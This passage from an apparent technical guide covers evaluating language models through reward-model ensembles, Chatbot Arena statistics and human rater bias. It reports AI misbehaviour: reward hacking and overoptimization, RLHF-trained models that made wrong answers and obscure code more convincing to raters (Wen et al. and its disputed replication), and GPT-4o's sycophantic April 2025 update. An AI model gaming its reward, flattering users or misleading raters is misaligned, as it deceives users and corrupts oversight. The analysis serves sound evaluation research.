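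"Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization" tests three ways of combining scores from several reward models: averaging them, taking the lowest, and subtracting a penalty for disagreement from the average. In best-of-n sampling with n up to 12,500, the last two showed no overoptimization, but averaging did when the labels were noisy. With noisy labels, ensembles raised the final gold reward by up to about 75% over a single reward model. In PPO, the last two methods also needed a KL penalty to prevent overoptimization, but a weight of 0.01 was enough. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which noticeably reduced the gold reward.

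Eisenstein and colleagues got less encouraging results with human preference data. Ensembles did better than single reward models, and those whose members came from different pretraining runs did best. But some faults survived because every member made the same mistake. Summaries became too short when the reward was for factual consistency and too long when it was for general quality, and chat models overused formulaic answers. The labels may partly explain the difference from Coste and colleagues' results. In their experiments, the gold reward model also produced the labels, apart from the random flips, so the labels contained no systematic bias that every member could learn.

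*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that as an ensemble of reward models grows, the resulting policy approaches the one that maximizes the members' average reward, including any bias they share. In the example with 16 answers, picking by the average score of a very large ensemble would raise the true gain from 1.25 points to 1.44. Without the shared error, the gain would be 1.77.

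New human labels on the policy's current text can correct errors that no ensemble of old reward models would catch. Gao and colleagues estimate that splitting a reinforcement learning run into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, adds βd·log k to the gold reward. With the invented coefficients, four rounds would raise the gain at 100 nats from 0.8 to 6.3. This assumes that the coefficients stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. Nobody has tested either assumption here, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain.

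### Zero points, averages and length

Raw scores from different reward models are not comparable. The two reward models fooled by the gibberish gave the same GPT-5 answers average scores that differed by more than 9 points. Reward models can differ both in where zero falls and in the size of a point. Gao and colleagues therefore shifted each reward model's scores so that the initial policy averaged zero, then rescaled them before comparing curves.

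Even a single reward model's scores are not comparable across prompts. Chang and colleagues scored three preference data sets with one reward model, and the chosen responses averaged 17.06, 9.60 and −4.23. The rejected responses in the first set averaged 12.08, higher than the chosen responses in the second. Differing offsets between reward models can also make an ensemble less reliable, because its lowest or median score then depends partly on those offsets. Eisenstein and colleagues addressed this by adding a term to the training loss that pushes the two scores in each pair to sum to zero.

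A few extreme outputs can also distort an average score. Suppose all of model A's answers score 12, while 90% of model B's score 10 and the other 10% are gibberish that scores 40. B has the higher average, 13, even though A's answer to every prompt is better. If evaluators instead count which model scores higher on each prompt, B wins only 10% of the time, and if they count unreadable answers as losses, it never wins. Reporting the median and the spread also helps, as does reading each model's highest-scoring answers, because overrated text is concentrated there.

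Length can raise a reward-model score even when the text is coherent. Stiennon and colleagues had people improve summaries with small edits, then looked at the edits that also shortened them. Other people preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, but the larger reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. Training on such scores encourages longer text.

A length penalty can help, but the one in *Rufus-Air* reduces only positive scores. Since the zero point can shift from prompt to prompt, an overlong answer may lose points on one prompt but not on another.

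The team can also apply the earlier length checks to reward scores, but a lead that shrinks when lengths are matched may still be real. In the summarization study, correcting for length cut the trained models' win rate against summaries people had written of their own posts by about 5 percentage points, but the larger model still won about 65% of the time.

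## Running blind human comparisons

A reward model can score one model's answers above another's because of features that no user would value, so the team should have people compare at least some of the answers. In a blind comparison, a rater sees a prompt with one answer from each model, doesn't know which model wrote which, and picks the better answer. Most mistakes come from preparing the comparisons badly and from drawing strong conclusions from too few votes.

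The largest test of the method is Chatbot Arena, a public voting site renamed Arena in early 2026. It handles about 60 million conversations a month.

### Preparing the comparisons

The prompts should be fresh and drawn at random from the requests the models will face. Repeated prompts can distort the result. Chatbot Arena keeps only a limited number of copies of its most common prompts, which removes about 10% of all votes, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*. Difficult prompts separate models more sharply, but a model that leads on them may not lead on ordinary requests.

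Raters can sometimes identify a model even when its name is hidden, because an answer may mention the company that built it or one model may respond noticeably faster. Showing both answers at once, after both are complete, hides the difference in speed. The person who hands out the comparisons also shouldn't know which model wrote which answer. Chatbot Arena reveals the names only after a vote and, according to Arena's *FAQ*, ignores votes cast once the names are visible. It also discards conversations in which a user tries to find out which model is answering.

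The team should randomize which answer appears on the left, because some raters favour one side. Suppose people prefer B's answer on 60% of prompts, but 10% of votes go to the left answer whatever it contains. B's win rate is 54% if A is always on the left, 64% if B is always on the left, and 59% if the order is random. In May 2026, Arena reported a bias towards the left answer in votes from a new source, head-to-head comparisons inserted into ordinary chats, and said it had added a term to its rating model to correct for the bias.

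Every rater should see the same question, with the same wording in every round. "Which answer is better?" leaves raters to decide whether accuracy matters more than tone, so the instructions should settle such conflicts. It also helps to ask whether each answer is acceptable, because model B can beat model A on most prompts even when both models' answers are useless.

Chatbot Arena gives raters four buttons: left is better, right is better, tie, and both are bad. In its public log for May 2023 to August 2024, 18.7% of votes were ties and 17.0% were "both are bad". Either vote usually counts as half a win for each model. Suppose raters see no difference in 36% of comparisons, and model B wins 55% of the rest. B's score is then 53.2%. If the team removed the tie button and those raters guessed, the expected score would still be 53.2%, but the 95% margin on 400 votes would grow from about 3.9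 points to 4.9.

### Choosing raters

Raters should know enough to judge the answers, which may rule out most of the public for code or medical questions. The people who labelled condition A's training pairs should not be the only raters, because A was trained to match their preferences.

No single rater should supply a large share of the votes. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) reports that the most active 1% of voters cast 22% of the votes in the Chatbot Arena data it studied. The team can also include a few pairs with an obvious answer, such as a normal reply against one of the loops from B's collapsed run, and exclude raters who often get them wrong. It should set the exclusion rule before looking at the results. These precautions don't stop careful raters from choosing a worse answer because it is longer, more flattering or more persuasive.

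### Measuring agreement

To measure how consistent the judgments are, the team should give some pairs to two or more raters. In this invented example, two raters judge the same 100 pairs.

| | Rater 2: A better | Rater 2: B better | Rater 2: tie | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1: A better | 34 | 8 | 3 | 45 |
| Rater 1: B better | 7 | 28 | 5 | 40 |
| Rater 1: tie | 4 | 4 | 7 | 15 |
| Total | 45 | 40 | 15 | 100 |

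They agree on 34 + 28 + 7 = 69 pairs. Some of that agreement would occur even if they voted at random in these proportions. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the share of pairs on which the two raters agree, and p_e is the share on which chance alone would make them agree. Here p_e is 0.45² + 0.40² + 0.15² = 0.385, so κ is (0.69 − 0.385) / 0.615, or about 0.50. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0.

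Kappa (κ) can be low even when raters agree on most pairs. Suppose two raters each prefer A 90% of the time and agree on 86% of pairs. Chance agreement is 0.9² + 0.1² = 82%, so κ is only 0.22. If the team records the same votes as "left" and "right" instead of "A" and "B", and the order is random, chance agreement falls to 50% and κ rises to 0.72. The first κ measures whether raters agree about which pairs are exceptions to the general preference for A, and the second measures whether they pick the same answer. The team should therefore report the raw agreement and how it coded the votes.

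The InstructGPT labellers' 72.6% agreement corresponds to a κ of about 0.45, if chance agreement was 50%. Some newer figures are lower. In the 2026 *TASTE* data on graphic designs, a randomly chosen rater matched the majority of a five-person panel 74.1% of the time, but this is easier than matching another rater, partly because the rater's own vote may count towards the majority. If it did, and there were only two options, two raters agreed just 54% to 61% of the time, a κ of roughly 0.1 to 0.2. Agreement depends so much on the task that the team should measure agreement among its own raters.

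A comparison with low agreement between raters can still be useful, but it needs more votes. Suppose most people would prefer B's answer on 60% of prompts, and each rater sides with the majority 84% of the time, the rate that 72.6% agreement implies if all pairs are equally hard. B's measured win rate will then be about 57%. By the formula below, detecting B's lead will take about 420 comparisons instead of about 190.

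### How many comparisons

A win rate near 50% measured on n independent comparisons has a standard error of about 0.5/√n. With 400 comparisons, the standard error is 2.5 percentage points, and the 95% margin is 1.96 times as large, or ±4.9 points. So a measured win rate of 54% is consistent with a true win rate from about 49% to 59%.

To plan a comparison, the team should decide what lead it wants to be able to detect. If the true win rate is p, the number of comparisons that gives an 80% chance of a result significantly different from 50% is about

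n = (1.96 · 0.5 + 0.84 · √(p(1 − p)))² / (p − 0.5)².

| True win rate | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|
| 60% | 190 |
| 55% | 780 |
| 54% | 1,220 |
| 52% | 4,900 |

Halving one model's lead over another roughly quadruples the number of comparisons needed to detect it. With 400 comparisons, a model with a true win rate of 55% has about an even chance of producing a significant result, so a team that finds no significant difference has learned little about whether the models differ.

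The team also has to decide in advance when to stop collecting comparisons. If it checks the result five times at equal intervals and stops as soon as the lead looks significant, two equally good models will appear to differ about 14% of the time rather than 5%.

These calculations apply to two particular trained models. If the team has trained A and B with four seeds each, it should divide the prompts among models from all the seeds, so that the votes don't all go to what may be one lucky run.

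### Comparing A with B directly

Many benchmarks compare each model with a common baseline, which lets evaluators add new models later without repeating the old comparisons, but this wastes votes when the goal is to choose between two models. If a team collects 800 votes comparing A directly with B, the standard error of the win rate is 0.5/√800, or 1.8 points. If it instead compares each model with the baseline 400 times, each win rate has a standard error of 2.5 points, and the standard error of their difference is 3.5 points. Detecting a 5-point lead with 80% power takes about 3,100 votes using the baseline, compared with 780 using direct comparisons.

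A weak baseline makes this worse. If B beats the baseline 85% of the time and A would beat B 55% of the time, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that A beats the baseline 87.4% of the time. A's 5-point lead shrinks to 2.4 points, which takes about 6,600 votes to detect. Using the same prompts for both models recovers some of the precision, because some prompts are hard for both. Comparisons with a baseline can also rank the wrong model first, as in the earlier example where changing the opponent reversed the order of two models.

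### Several votes on one prompt

Suppose five people judge each of 200 pairs, giving 1,000 votes. Treating the votes as independent gives a margin of ±3.1 points, which is too narrow. If B happens to write a poor answer to one prompt, all five raters will probably vote against it, so their votes contain less information than votes on five different prompts.

If m people vote on each pair and the correlation between two votes on the same pair is ρ, the variance of the win rate is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as large as with independent votes. When each model wins about half the comparisons, ρ equals kappa. With ρ = 0.45 and five votes per pair, the factor is 2.8, so the 1,000 votes are worth about 360 independent ones and the margin is ±5.2 points. Even unlimited votes on the same 200 pairs would leave a margin of ±4.6 points. It is better to collect most votes on new prompts and collect several votes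 per pair only on a subset of perhaps 100 pairs, to measure agreement.

Votes can also be correlated because the same person cast them or because something affected all voters in the same week. Even with more than a million votes, Chen, Zheng and Zhu's main result had a standard error of 0.07 points when they allowed for correlation only among votes on the same two models. It rose to 0.18 when they also allowed for correlation within each week.

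The simplest correction is to average the votes on each prompt and calculate the standard error from the spread of those averages. If raters also differ a lot, the team can fit a regression with separate effects for raters and prompts, as *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) recommends. This method was designed mainly to check automated graders against people, but it also applies to a panel of human raters. It can separate a rater's habit across all items from disagreement about particular items.

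### Rating more than two models

Ten models form 45 pairs, and a table of 45 win rates is hard to read. The Bradley–Terry model, introduced earlier for individual responses, can condense the table into one rating per model. It sets the probability that model i beats model j to σ(θ_i − θ_j), and we fit it by choosing the ratings θ that make the observed votes most likely. At the best fit, each model's expected number of wins equals its actual number.

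Suppose the team adds the starting model and collects 100 votes on each pair. A beats B 60 times and beats the starting model 65 times, and B beats the starting model 60 times. In total, A has 125 wins, B has 100 and the starting model has 75. With B's rating fixed at zero, the fitted ratings are about 0.34 for A and −0.34 for the starting model.

Leaderboards usually convert these ratings to the Elo scale, which comes from chess. Multiplying by 400/ln 10, about 174, gives A +60 and the starting model −60. On this scale,

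P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−Δ/400)),

where Δ is i's lead in points. A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of comparisons, and a lead of 400 means odds of ten to one. As with reward scores, someone has to fix the zero point. Chatbot Arena's published method sets one older model, Mixtral 8x7B, at 1,114. For ties, it counts each win as two wins and each tie as one win and one loss.

Small Elo leads mean little in practice. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese summary of the site's rankings for the week of November 16, lists Gemini 4 Carbon first with 1,527 points and Gemini 4 Argon second with 1,520. A model with a 7-point lead wins 51% of comparisons, and detecting that lead reliably would take about 19,000 direct votes. The models ranked seventh to tenth were within 2 points of each other, so their order could easily be due to chance.

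### Preferences that go in a circle

Giving each model a single rating assumes that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A usually beats C. This can fail even when every rater is consistent. Suppose a third of raters rank the models A, B, C from best to worst, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each with two thirds of the votes. This is called an intransitive cycle.

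A ranking cannot represent a cycle, in which model A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. If each of these win rates is 60% and every pair has the same number of votes, the best-fitting ratings are all equal. They predict 50% for every pair, which is wrong by 10 percentage points.

If some pairs get more votes than others, the ranking can depend on how often each pair was compared. With 300 votes on A against B and 100 on each of the other pairs, A gets +20 points, C gets 0 and B gets −20. A comes first because it was compared most often with B, which it beats, even though C beats A 60% of the time. Since July 2025, Arena has given less weight to votes on combinations that come up often. In this example, weighting each pair equally would make the three ratings equal again, but the predictions for individual pairs would still be wrong.

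The team can look for cycles by comparing each pair's measured win rate with the rate that the ratings predict. Chance alone will produce a cycle among three equally good models in a quarter of experiments, so a cycle deserves attention only if all three leads are larger than their margins of error. To choose between A and B, the team can avoid the problem by relying on the direct comparison between them.

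### Private variants and selective publication

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) found that some companies tested many unreleased models on Chatbot Arena under code names and published a score only for the version they released. Meta tested 27 private variants before it launched Llama 4. Academic laboratories tested none during the period studied.

Selecting the best of many noisy scores inflates the result, as it does when a team picks the best of many training runs. To show this on the live site, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them on the leaderboard. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. A simulation produced larger gains, but the paper's figures for their size are inconsistent: about 100 points from 10 variants in one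 place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* argues that the simulated gain depends on an arbitrary assumption about how much variants differ. It puts the real gain at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and says this gain shrinks towards zero as new votes arrive. The identical models' scores had overlapping confidence intervals. The reply also points out that any provider may test several variants and that the testing policy had been public since March 2024.

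Eleven points is a plausible estimate of the part of the gain that comes from noise. A rating based on 3,000 votes against well-matched opponents has a standard error of about 6 points, so the best of 50 equally good variants would score about 14 points too high. The reply is also right that a 17-point gap between identical models is within the margin of error. But if the variants really differ, picking the highest-scoring one also selects for whatever Chatbot Arena's voters like, and new votes from the same kind of voters won't remove that advantage. The software developer Simon Willison objected that the platform's first response ignored the incentive to submit dozens of models and hide the poor scores.

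Both sides have an interest in the outcome. "The Leaderboard Illusion" discloses that several of its researchers work at Cohere, which has models on LMArena's leaderboard. The paper found that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of LMArena's data, and that training on such data raised a model's win rate on Arena-Hard from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena replied that Arena-Hard uses an automated judge, so it can't establish a gain in human votes.

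Arena's current rules, in *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still let providers test several anonymous variants and receive the results privately. To be listed, a model must be publicly available and have at least 1,000 votes. If it was tested before release, its score remains "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive, which corrects most of the inflation from noise. The scores of variants that a provider never releases stay private, though Singh and colleagues had asked the site to publish them all.

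If a team has raters judge five checkpoints of B and then selects one, it should collect new votes on new prompts for that checkpoint and report how many checkpoints it tried.

### When two votes decide first place

In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change a leaderboard's top model. Trying every combination would take far too long, so they used an approximation to find the most influential votes, then removed them and fitted the ratings again to confirm the change. In a public sample of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes, removing two (0.003%) swapped two versions of GPT-4 at the top.

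In both votes, the second-place version had lost to a model ranked 43rd or lower. Surprising results affect Bradley–Terry ratings the most, because each vote's effect is proportional to the difference between the result and the predicted probability. Losing to a model it was expected to beat 90% of the time lowers a model's rating nearly twice as much as losing to an equally rated model.

Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, searched the same votes with a similar method and changed which model ranked first by removing five votes or reversing three. They also set a harder test, in which the lower model had to overtake the higher one by enough that their confidence intervals no longer overlapped. This took about 13 times as many changes on average across their data sets.

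Two votes could decide the order only because the two models were almost tied, and nobody would remove exactly those two votes by chance. These results therefore don't show that human votes are unreliable in general. It is a mistake, though, to rank two models first and second when the data can't separate them. On MT-Bench, which has 80 carefully written questions and expert raters, Huang and colleagues had to remove 92 of 3,355 votes (2.74%) to change the winner. That set compared only six models, so larger gaps between them may be part of the reason it took more votes.

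The team can run a simpler check on its own comparison by counting how many votes would have to be reversed to produce a tie. If B leads A by 410 to 390, that number is only 10, and the lead is well within the margin of error.

### Raters whose standards rise

The raters may change even if the models stay the same. Chen, Zheng and Zhu studied 1,260,967 votes cast on Chatbot Arena between May 2023 and August 2024. They included only pairs of models with fixed versions, so a change in the votes on a pair could not come from an update to either model.

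The share of "both are bad" votes for the same pair of models rose by an average of 1.71 percentage points a month. Fourteen pairs had many votes both early and late in the period, and the share rose in all of them, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. The ranking held steady, and among votes that chose one answer, the stronger model's share showed no trend in 2024, while "both are bad" votes rose by about 14 points. The stronger model's share fell in the first months of the data, but those months had few votes.

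Rising standards explain the whole pattern better than any of the alternatives tested, including harder prompts. Controlling for language, topic, difficulty and conversation length reduced the trend only from 1.71 to 1.57 points a month, and it was still 1.30 for easy single-turn prompts in English. The same voters also became harsher about the same pairs, and people who joined later were harsher from their first recorded vote. The log identifies voters only by network address, and it doesn't contain the prompts, so some change in what people asked could have gone undetected. It is unknown whether standards have kept rising since August 2024.

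An acceptability score from January is not comparable with one from June. Suppose raters accept 80% of A's answers in January and 78% of a retrained version's answers in June, while the acceptance rate for a frozen reference model, one whose weights and settings never change, falls from 70% to 62%. The retrained version scores 2 points lower than A did, but it leads the reference model by 16 points, whereas A led it by 10.

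Chen, Zheng and Zhu tested this kind of correction on 18 models. For each model, they estimated the monthly drift from pairs that didn't include it and subtracted that drift from its own results. The correction reduced the average upward trend in "both are bad" votes from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. It worked because the drift was similar for most models, both weak and strong.

The team should keep at least one frozen reference model in every round to put ratings from different rounds on the same scale. If January's and June's comparisons have no model in common, their Elo scales have no shared zero point, and a rating of +60 in one can't be compared with +60 in the other.

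The reference also needs many votes, because its sampling error adds to the error in the corrected result. If each of the four percentages in the example comes from 400 independent answers, the 6-point improvement has a margin of error of about ±8.6 points. To find out whether retraining helped, the team can save A's January answers and, in June, have raters compare them directly with the new version's answers to the same prompts. The same raters then judge both versions by the same standard, and every vote helps measure the difference between them.

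## When human raters prefer the worse answer

Human raters can pick the wrong model even when a comparison uses fresh prompts, a random order and thousands of votes, because they can all make the same mistake.

### Errors that more votes cure and errors they don't

Random mistakes by raters, like random errors in a reward model, shrink the better model's lead without reversing it, so evaluators can still identify the better model if they collect enough votes.

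Raters' mistakes can reverse the result if they all favour one model. Suppose people with time to check everything would prefer model A's answer on 55% of prompts and model B's on 45%. But B always sounds more confident, and 15% of votes go to the more confident answer whatever it contains. B's expected win rate is then 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.45 = 53.3%. A careful team with 400 votes would call the result a tie, but with 10,000 votes it would confidently pick the wrong model.

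High agreement between raters doesn't show that their judgments are right, since people who share a bias agree with each other more. Inconsistent raters can also skew the results. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found that removing the least consistent raters from preference data changed the majority verdict on whether a text was harmful for 18.6% of prompts, and moved average ratings by over 13 points on a 100-point scale. If those raters' errors had been purely random, they would mostly have averaged out.

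A bias shared by labellers and raters would tend to help A, which learned from human labels, just as it would on held-out pairs. Using different people as raters removes the quirks of the original labellers but not the weaknesses that people share.

### Length and formatting

In *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026) estimated what Chatbot Arena users vote for. They took about 115,000 votes from 2024 and 2025 and had a language model score the accuracy of every answer from 0 to 10. They fitted a statistical model in which each vote depends on the answers' accuracy, length, formatting and tone, and on which language models wrote them.

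Accuracy mattered most, but mainly at the low end of the scale. An answer scoring 7 for accuracy beat an otherwise identical one scoring 3 about 73% of the time, while a perfect answer beat one scoring 7 only 57% of the time. An answer one standard deviation longer than its rival, on a logarithmic scale, won 60% of the time. The extra length raises the log-odds of winning by 0.39, and losing three points of accuracy lowers them by 0.29, so an answer scoring 7 should beat a perfect one that is shorter by that amount about 52% of the time.

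This may not be a mistake, since a longer answer may explain more, which the accuracy score doesn't measure. The scores also contain errors, which would make users seem to care less about accuracy than they do. The estimate that 16% of users give accuracy no weight is even less certain, because it assumes that nobody prefers inaccurate answers, and the data fit equally well if 10% of users mildly do. The results do show that such votes are a poor way to detect small differences in accuracy. In the older HH-RLHF data, Oprea and Bâra found a consistent but modest preference for longer responses, too weak to separate chosen from rejected responses by itself.

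A preference for formatting is also hard to interpret, because a well-organized answer may be better in other ways too. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) reports on a sample of 2,500 pairs from a popular training set for reward models. When only one answer had lists or similar structure, people chose it 65.5% of the time. To isolate the cause, the researchers had a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate mainly one feature: length, structure, jargon, vagueness or agreement with the user. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. On average, people slightly disliked the exaggerated features, with a correlation of −0.12.

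Lists were an exception. Reward models strongly preferred the structured versions, yet disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of these pairs, so people must usually have preferred them too. Fradkin and colleagues estimate that an answer with a table wins 54% of the time with an average user, but that 42% of users would rather not have the table. The effect of formatting on a win rate can therefore depend on who votes.

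*compar:IA* (2026), which describes the French government's site for comparing language models, says that length, tone and formatting sway votes, likely partly because some voters don't read both answers. It also argues that many of these effects come from how people judge text, rather than from slips, and so are hard to remove while collecting votes.

### Confident tone

The clearest evidence on tone comes from *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023). The researchers gave several models hidden instructions to answer either authoritatively or in a cautious, uncertain way. Crowdworkers then marked errors in the answers, and the researchers carefully checked a subset themselves to estimate the true error rates.

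The crowdworkers missed factual errors, and missed more of them when the answer sounded assertive. They reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, but the researchers found fewer, apparently because the cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims.

Carelessness among raters can't explain this. The experiment included answers to the wrong prompt as an attention check, and raters marked these down more than 97% of the time. But they also rated these answers as less factual, although they had been instructed to judge facts regardless of the prompt. Once they had decided an answer was bad, they seem to have expected every kind of fault in it.

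Scores for assertiveness and overall quality had a correlation of 0.68. This alone doesn't show that assertiveness raised the quality scores, since better answers may also sound more assertive. The comparison with the researchers' own checks is stronger evidence, though those checks were not strictly unbiased.

### Agreement with the rater

People are also more likely to prefer a response that matches their views, according to Anthropic's *Towards understanding sycophancy in language models* (2023). Both people and reward models sometimes chose a convincingly written response that agreed with the user over a correct one. Researchers call this kind of agreement sycophancy. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) derives conditions under which a bias in preference data carries over into the reward and then into the model's behaviour.

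In Bharadwaj and colleagues' controlled pairs, however, people picked the sycophantic version only about half the time. The two results may be compatible. The paper's printed example is crude flattery about the user's "insightful question", and the raters judged replies to opinions that someone else had supposedly expressed. People may react differently when the opinion is their own. If so, hired raters could underestimate how much real users reward agreement.

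### Training that made wrong answers more convincing

If raters have predictable weaknesses, preference training might teach a model to exploit them. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) tested this by having people judge answers a model gave before and after this training, on tasks with known correct answers.

In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a roughly 5,000-token story and argued for its choice. Thirty-five raters, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had the story and three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students experienced in Python had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could write and run their own tests. Raters earned more for correct judgments and didn't know which model had produced an answer.

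The researchers trained the models with PPO. For reading, they used two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and one on Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, the reward depended only on whether a program passed the two easiest tests for the problem, because a pilot study had shown that raters usually wrote only two or three simple tests.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | False approvals, before and after | All rating errors, before and after |
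|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judged arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0%, 65.1% | 42.9%, 58.5% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 46.7%, 70.2% | 40.8%, 48.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6%, 47.9% | 31.3%, 45.7% |

Correctness hardly improved in any of the three. A false approval is a wrong answer that a rater accepts as correct, and the table counts these only on questions that both models got wrong. The raters didn't put less effort into checking the trained models' answers. They used the full three minutes for reading with both models, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's.

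After training, the reading model's arguments were more consistent and contained more believable invented evidence. The programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so raters relied on tests instead of reading the code. One program passed all four tests a rater wrote but only 26.8% of the full test suite.

Wen and colleagues also trained models with true correctness as the reward. Correctness rose, and false approvals rose much less. This suggests that the flawed rewards caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

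### The failed replication

The paper presented its training as a standard pipeline. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute this in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, which they posted in December 2025 and which later appeared in the blog track of ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference. While trying to build on the original code, they noticed that the reading models they trained chose the same letter about 98% of the time. The original starting model already answered "B" to 88.5% of questions.

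They traced the problem to missing information. During training, the code cut each story to roughly its first 482 tokens before passing it to the model. GPT-4o judged that 88.6% of the shortened training stories and 86.4% of the shortened validation stories lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward model received only the question, the two options and the model's argument, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it against the story. An appendix table in the original paper lists these inputs without the story, but the paper doesn't discuss the omission.

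Chandna and colleagues then reran the reading experiment with an Arena-trained reward model. They gave the full story to both models, replaced Llama 2 7B with Llama 3.1 8B, which accepts much longer texts, and changed the prompts so that the model reasoned before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. In the original experiment, it had fallen from about 52% to about 50%.

Since they had changed several things at once, they also ran a version that kept the new model and prompts but brought back the shortened stories and the uninformed reward model. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the gain came from the full story. But there was no reward hacking, which they defined as accuracy falling as the reward rose. The new model or prompts must therefore have made some difference too, although their summary attributes the original reward hacking entirely to the missing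 information.

In the version of the critique on the forum LessWrong (2025), Wen and colleagues reply that the flaws in the reward models were deliberate, and that they never prompted, fine-tuned or rewarded the language models to deceive people. They say the reward model wasn't given the story because real raters with limited time can't check a long text either. They add that truncation is common in reinforcement learning software, and that many companies can't afford to train on long texts.

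The reply is right that a flawed reward is different from a reward for deception, but it is less convincing on realism. As Chandna and colleagues point out, judges in the earlier research cited in the reply had other help, such as a tool that verified quotations or an opponent arguing the other side. A human rater with three minutes can also look up a quotation in the story, which the reward model could not do. A policy that cannot see the relevant passage can learn little except how to argue for a guess.

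### What is left of the finding

The human results still hold for these models. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, and they found nothing to suggest that the original raters' judgments were recorded or counted wrongly. People accepted more wrong answers after the models were trained, even though the reward came from an automated stand-in. That is good evidence that training a model against a judge that can't check facts can make the model harder for people to judge.

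It is poor evidence that ordinary preference training usually does this, or that false approvals would typically rise by 24 points. The rerun suggests that a model with access to the facts may earn reward more easily by answering correctly. But it covered only one of the three settings and had no human raters, so it can't show whether the more accurate model's remaining errors had also become more persuasive.

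The criticisms weaken the programming result less. The experiment's code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code, but the critics say they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. Still, the result rests on ten raters and barely reached statistical significance (p = 0.049), and the reward came from two tests rather than a model of human preferences.

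Later work doesn't always reflect the dispute. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites the original paper as showing that preference-trained models learn to defend incorrect answers with more convincing evidence. This is true of the models in the experiment, but too broad as a claim about all such models.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it much more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Because this happened in a deployed product, it avoids the doubts about an artificial set-up, though it was not a controlled experiment.

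Before the release, OpenAI's offline evaluations generally looked good. So did its A/B tests, in which a small number of users tried the new model and OpenAI compared it with the old one on ratings, side-by-side choices and usage. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process. It chose to release the model based on the users' approval, despite the testers' unease.

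By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that the behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day.

According to OpenAI's early assessment, several changes that had each looked beneficial may have together caused the problem. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which may have weakened the main reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check. The A/B tests also counted these ratings. If users tend to reward agreement, the training and part of the test shared a bias, and a larger A/B test would probably have produced the same favorable result.

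User feedback after the full release helped expose the fault, possibly because people can enjoy a single flattering answer and still object once they notice the pattern. OpenAI doesn't say which signals were decisive.

OpenAI said it would treat problems such as deception, unreliability and poor personality as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B tests look good. It was adding sycophancy tests to its release process, and promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests, and sometimes let volunteers try a model first. It also promised to announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations. These commitments address the failure, but OpenAI did not specify in the post how much unease among testers would block a release. Without that threshold, it could again have to weigh testers' vague worries against favourable test results.

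### Test items with known answers

The most direct way to measure systematic error is to have raters judge answers the team already knows to be right or wrong. These should be real outputs from A and B, including fluent, confident mistakes. An obviously broken answer only tests whether raters are paying attention, and the raters in Hosking and colleagues' study were paying attention.

Suppose raters approve a share t of correct answers and a share f of wrong ones. If a share c of a model's answers is correct, then

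approval rate = ct + (1 − c)f, so c = (approval rate − f) / (t − f).

Suppose raters approve 90% of correct answers from either model, but 40% of model A's wrong answers and 60% of model B's. If A is right 60% of the time and B 55%, raters approve 70% of A's answers and 76.5% of B's, so they favour the less accurate model. B's accuracy can be calculated from its approval rates: (0.765 − 0.60) / (0.90 − 0.60) = 55%.

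The team must estimate f separately for each model, because training may have changed it. The correction also magnifies sampling error. With 400 judgments, B's approval rate has a standard error of 2.1 points, but dividing by 0.30 raises it to 7 points, before counting any uncertainty in t and f. Known answers exist mainly for tasks such as math, code and reading questions, so the correction is of little use for judging advice or essays.

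### More time, experts and tools

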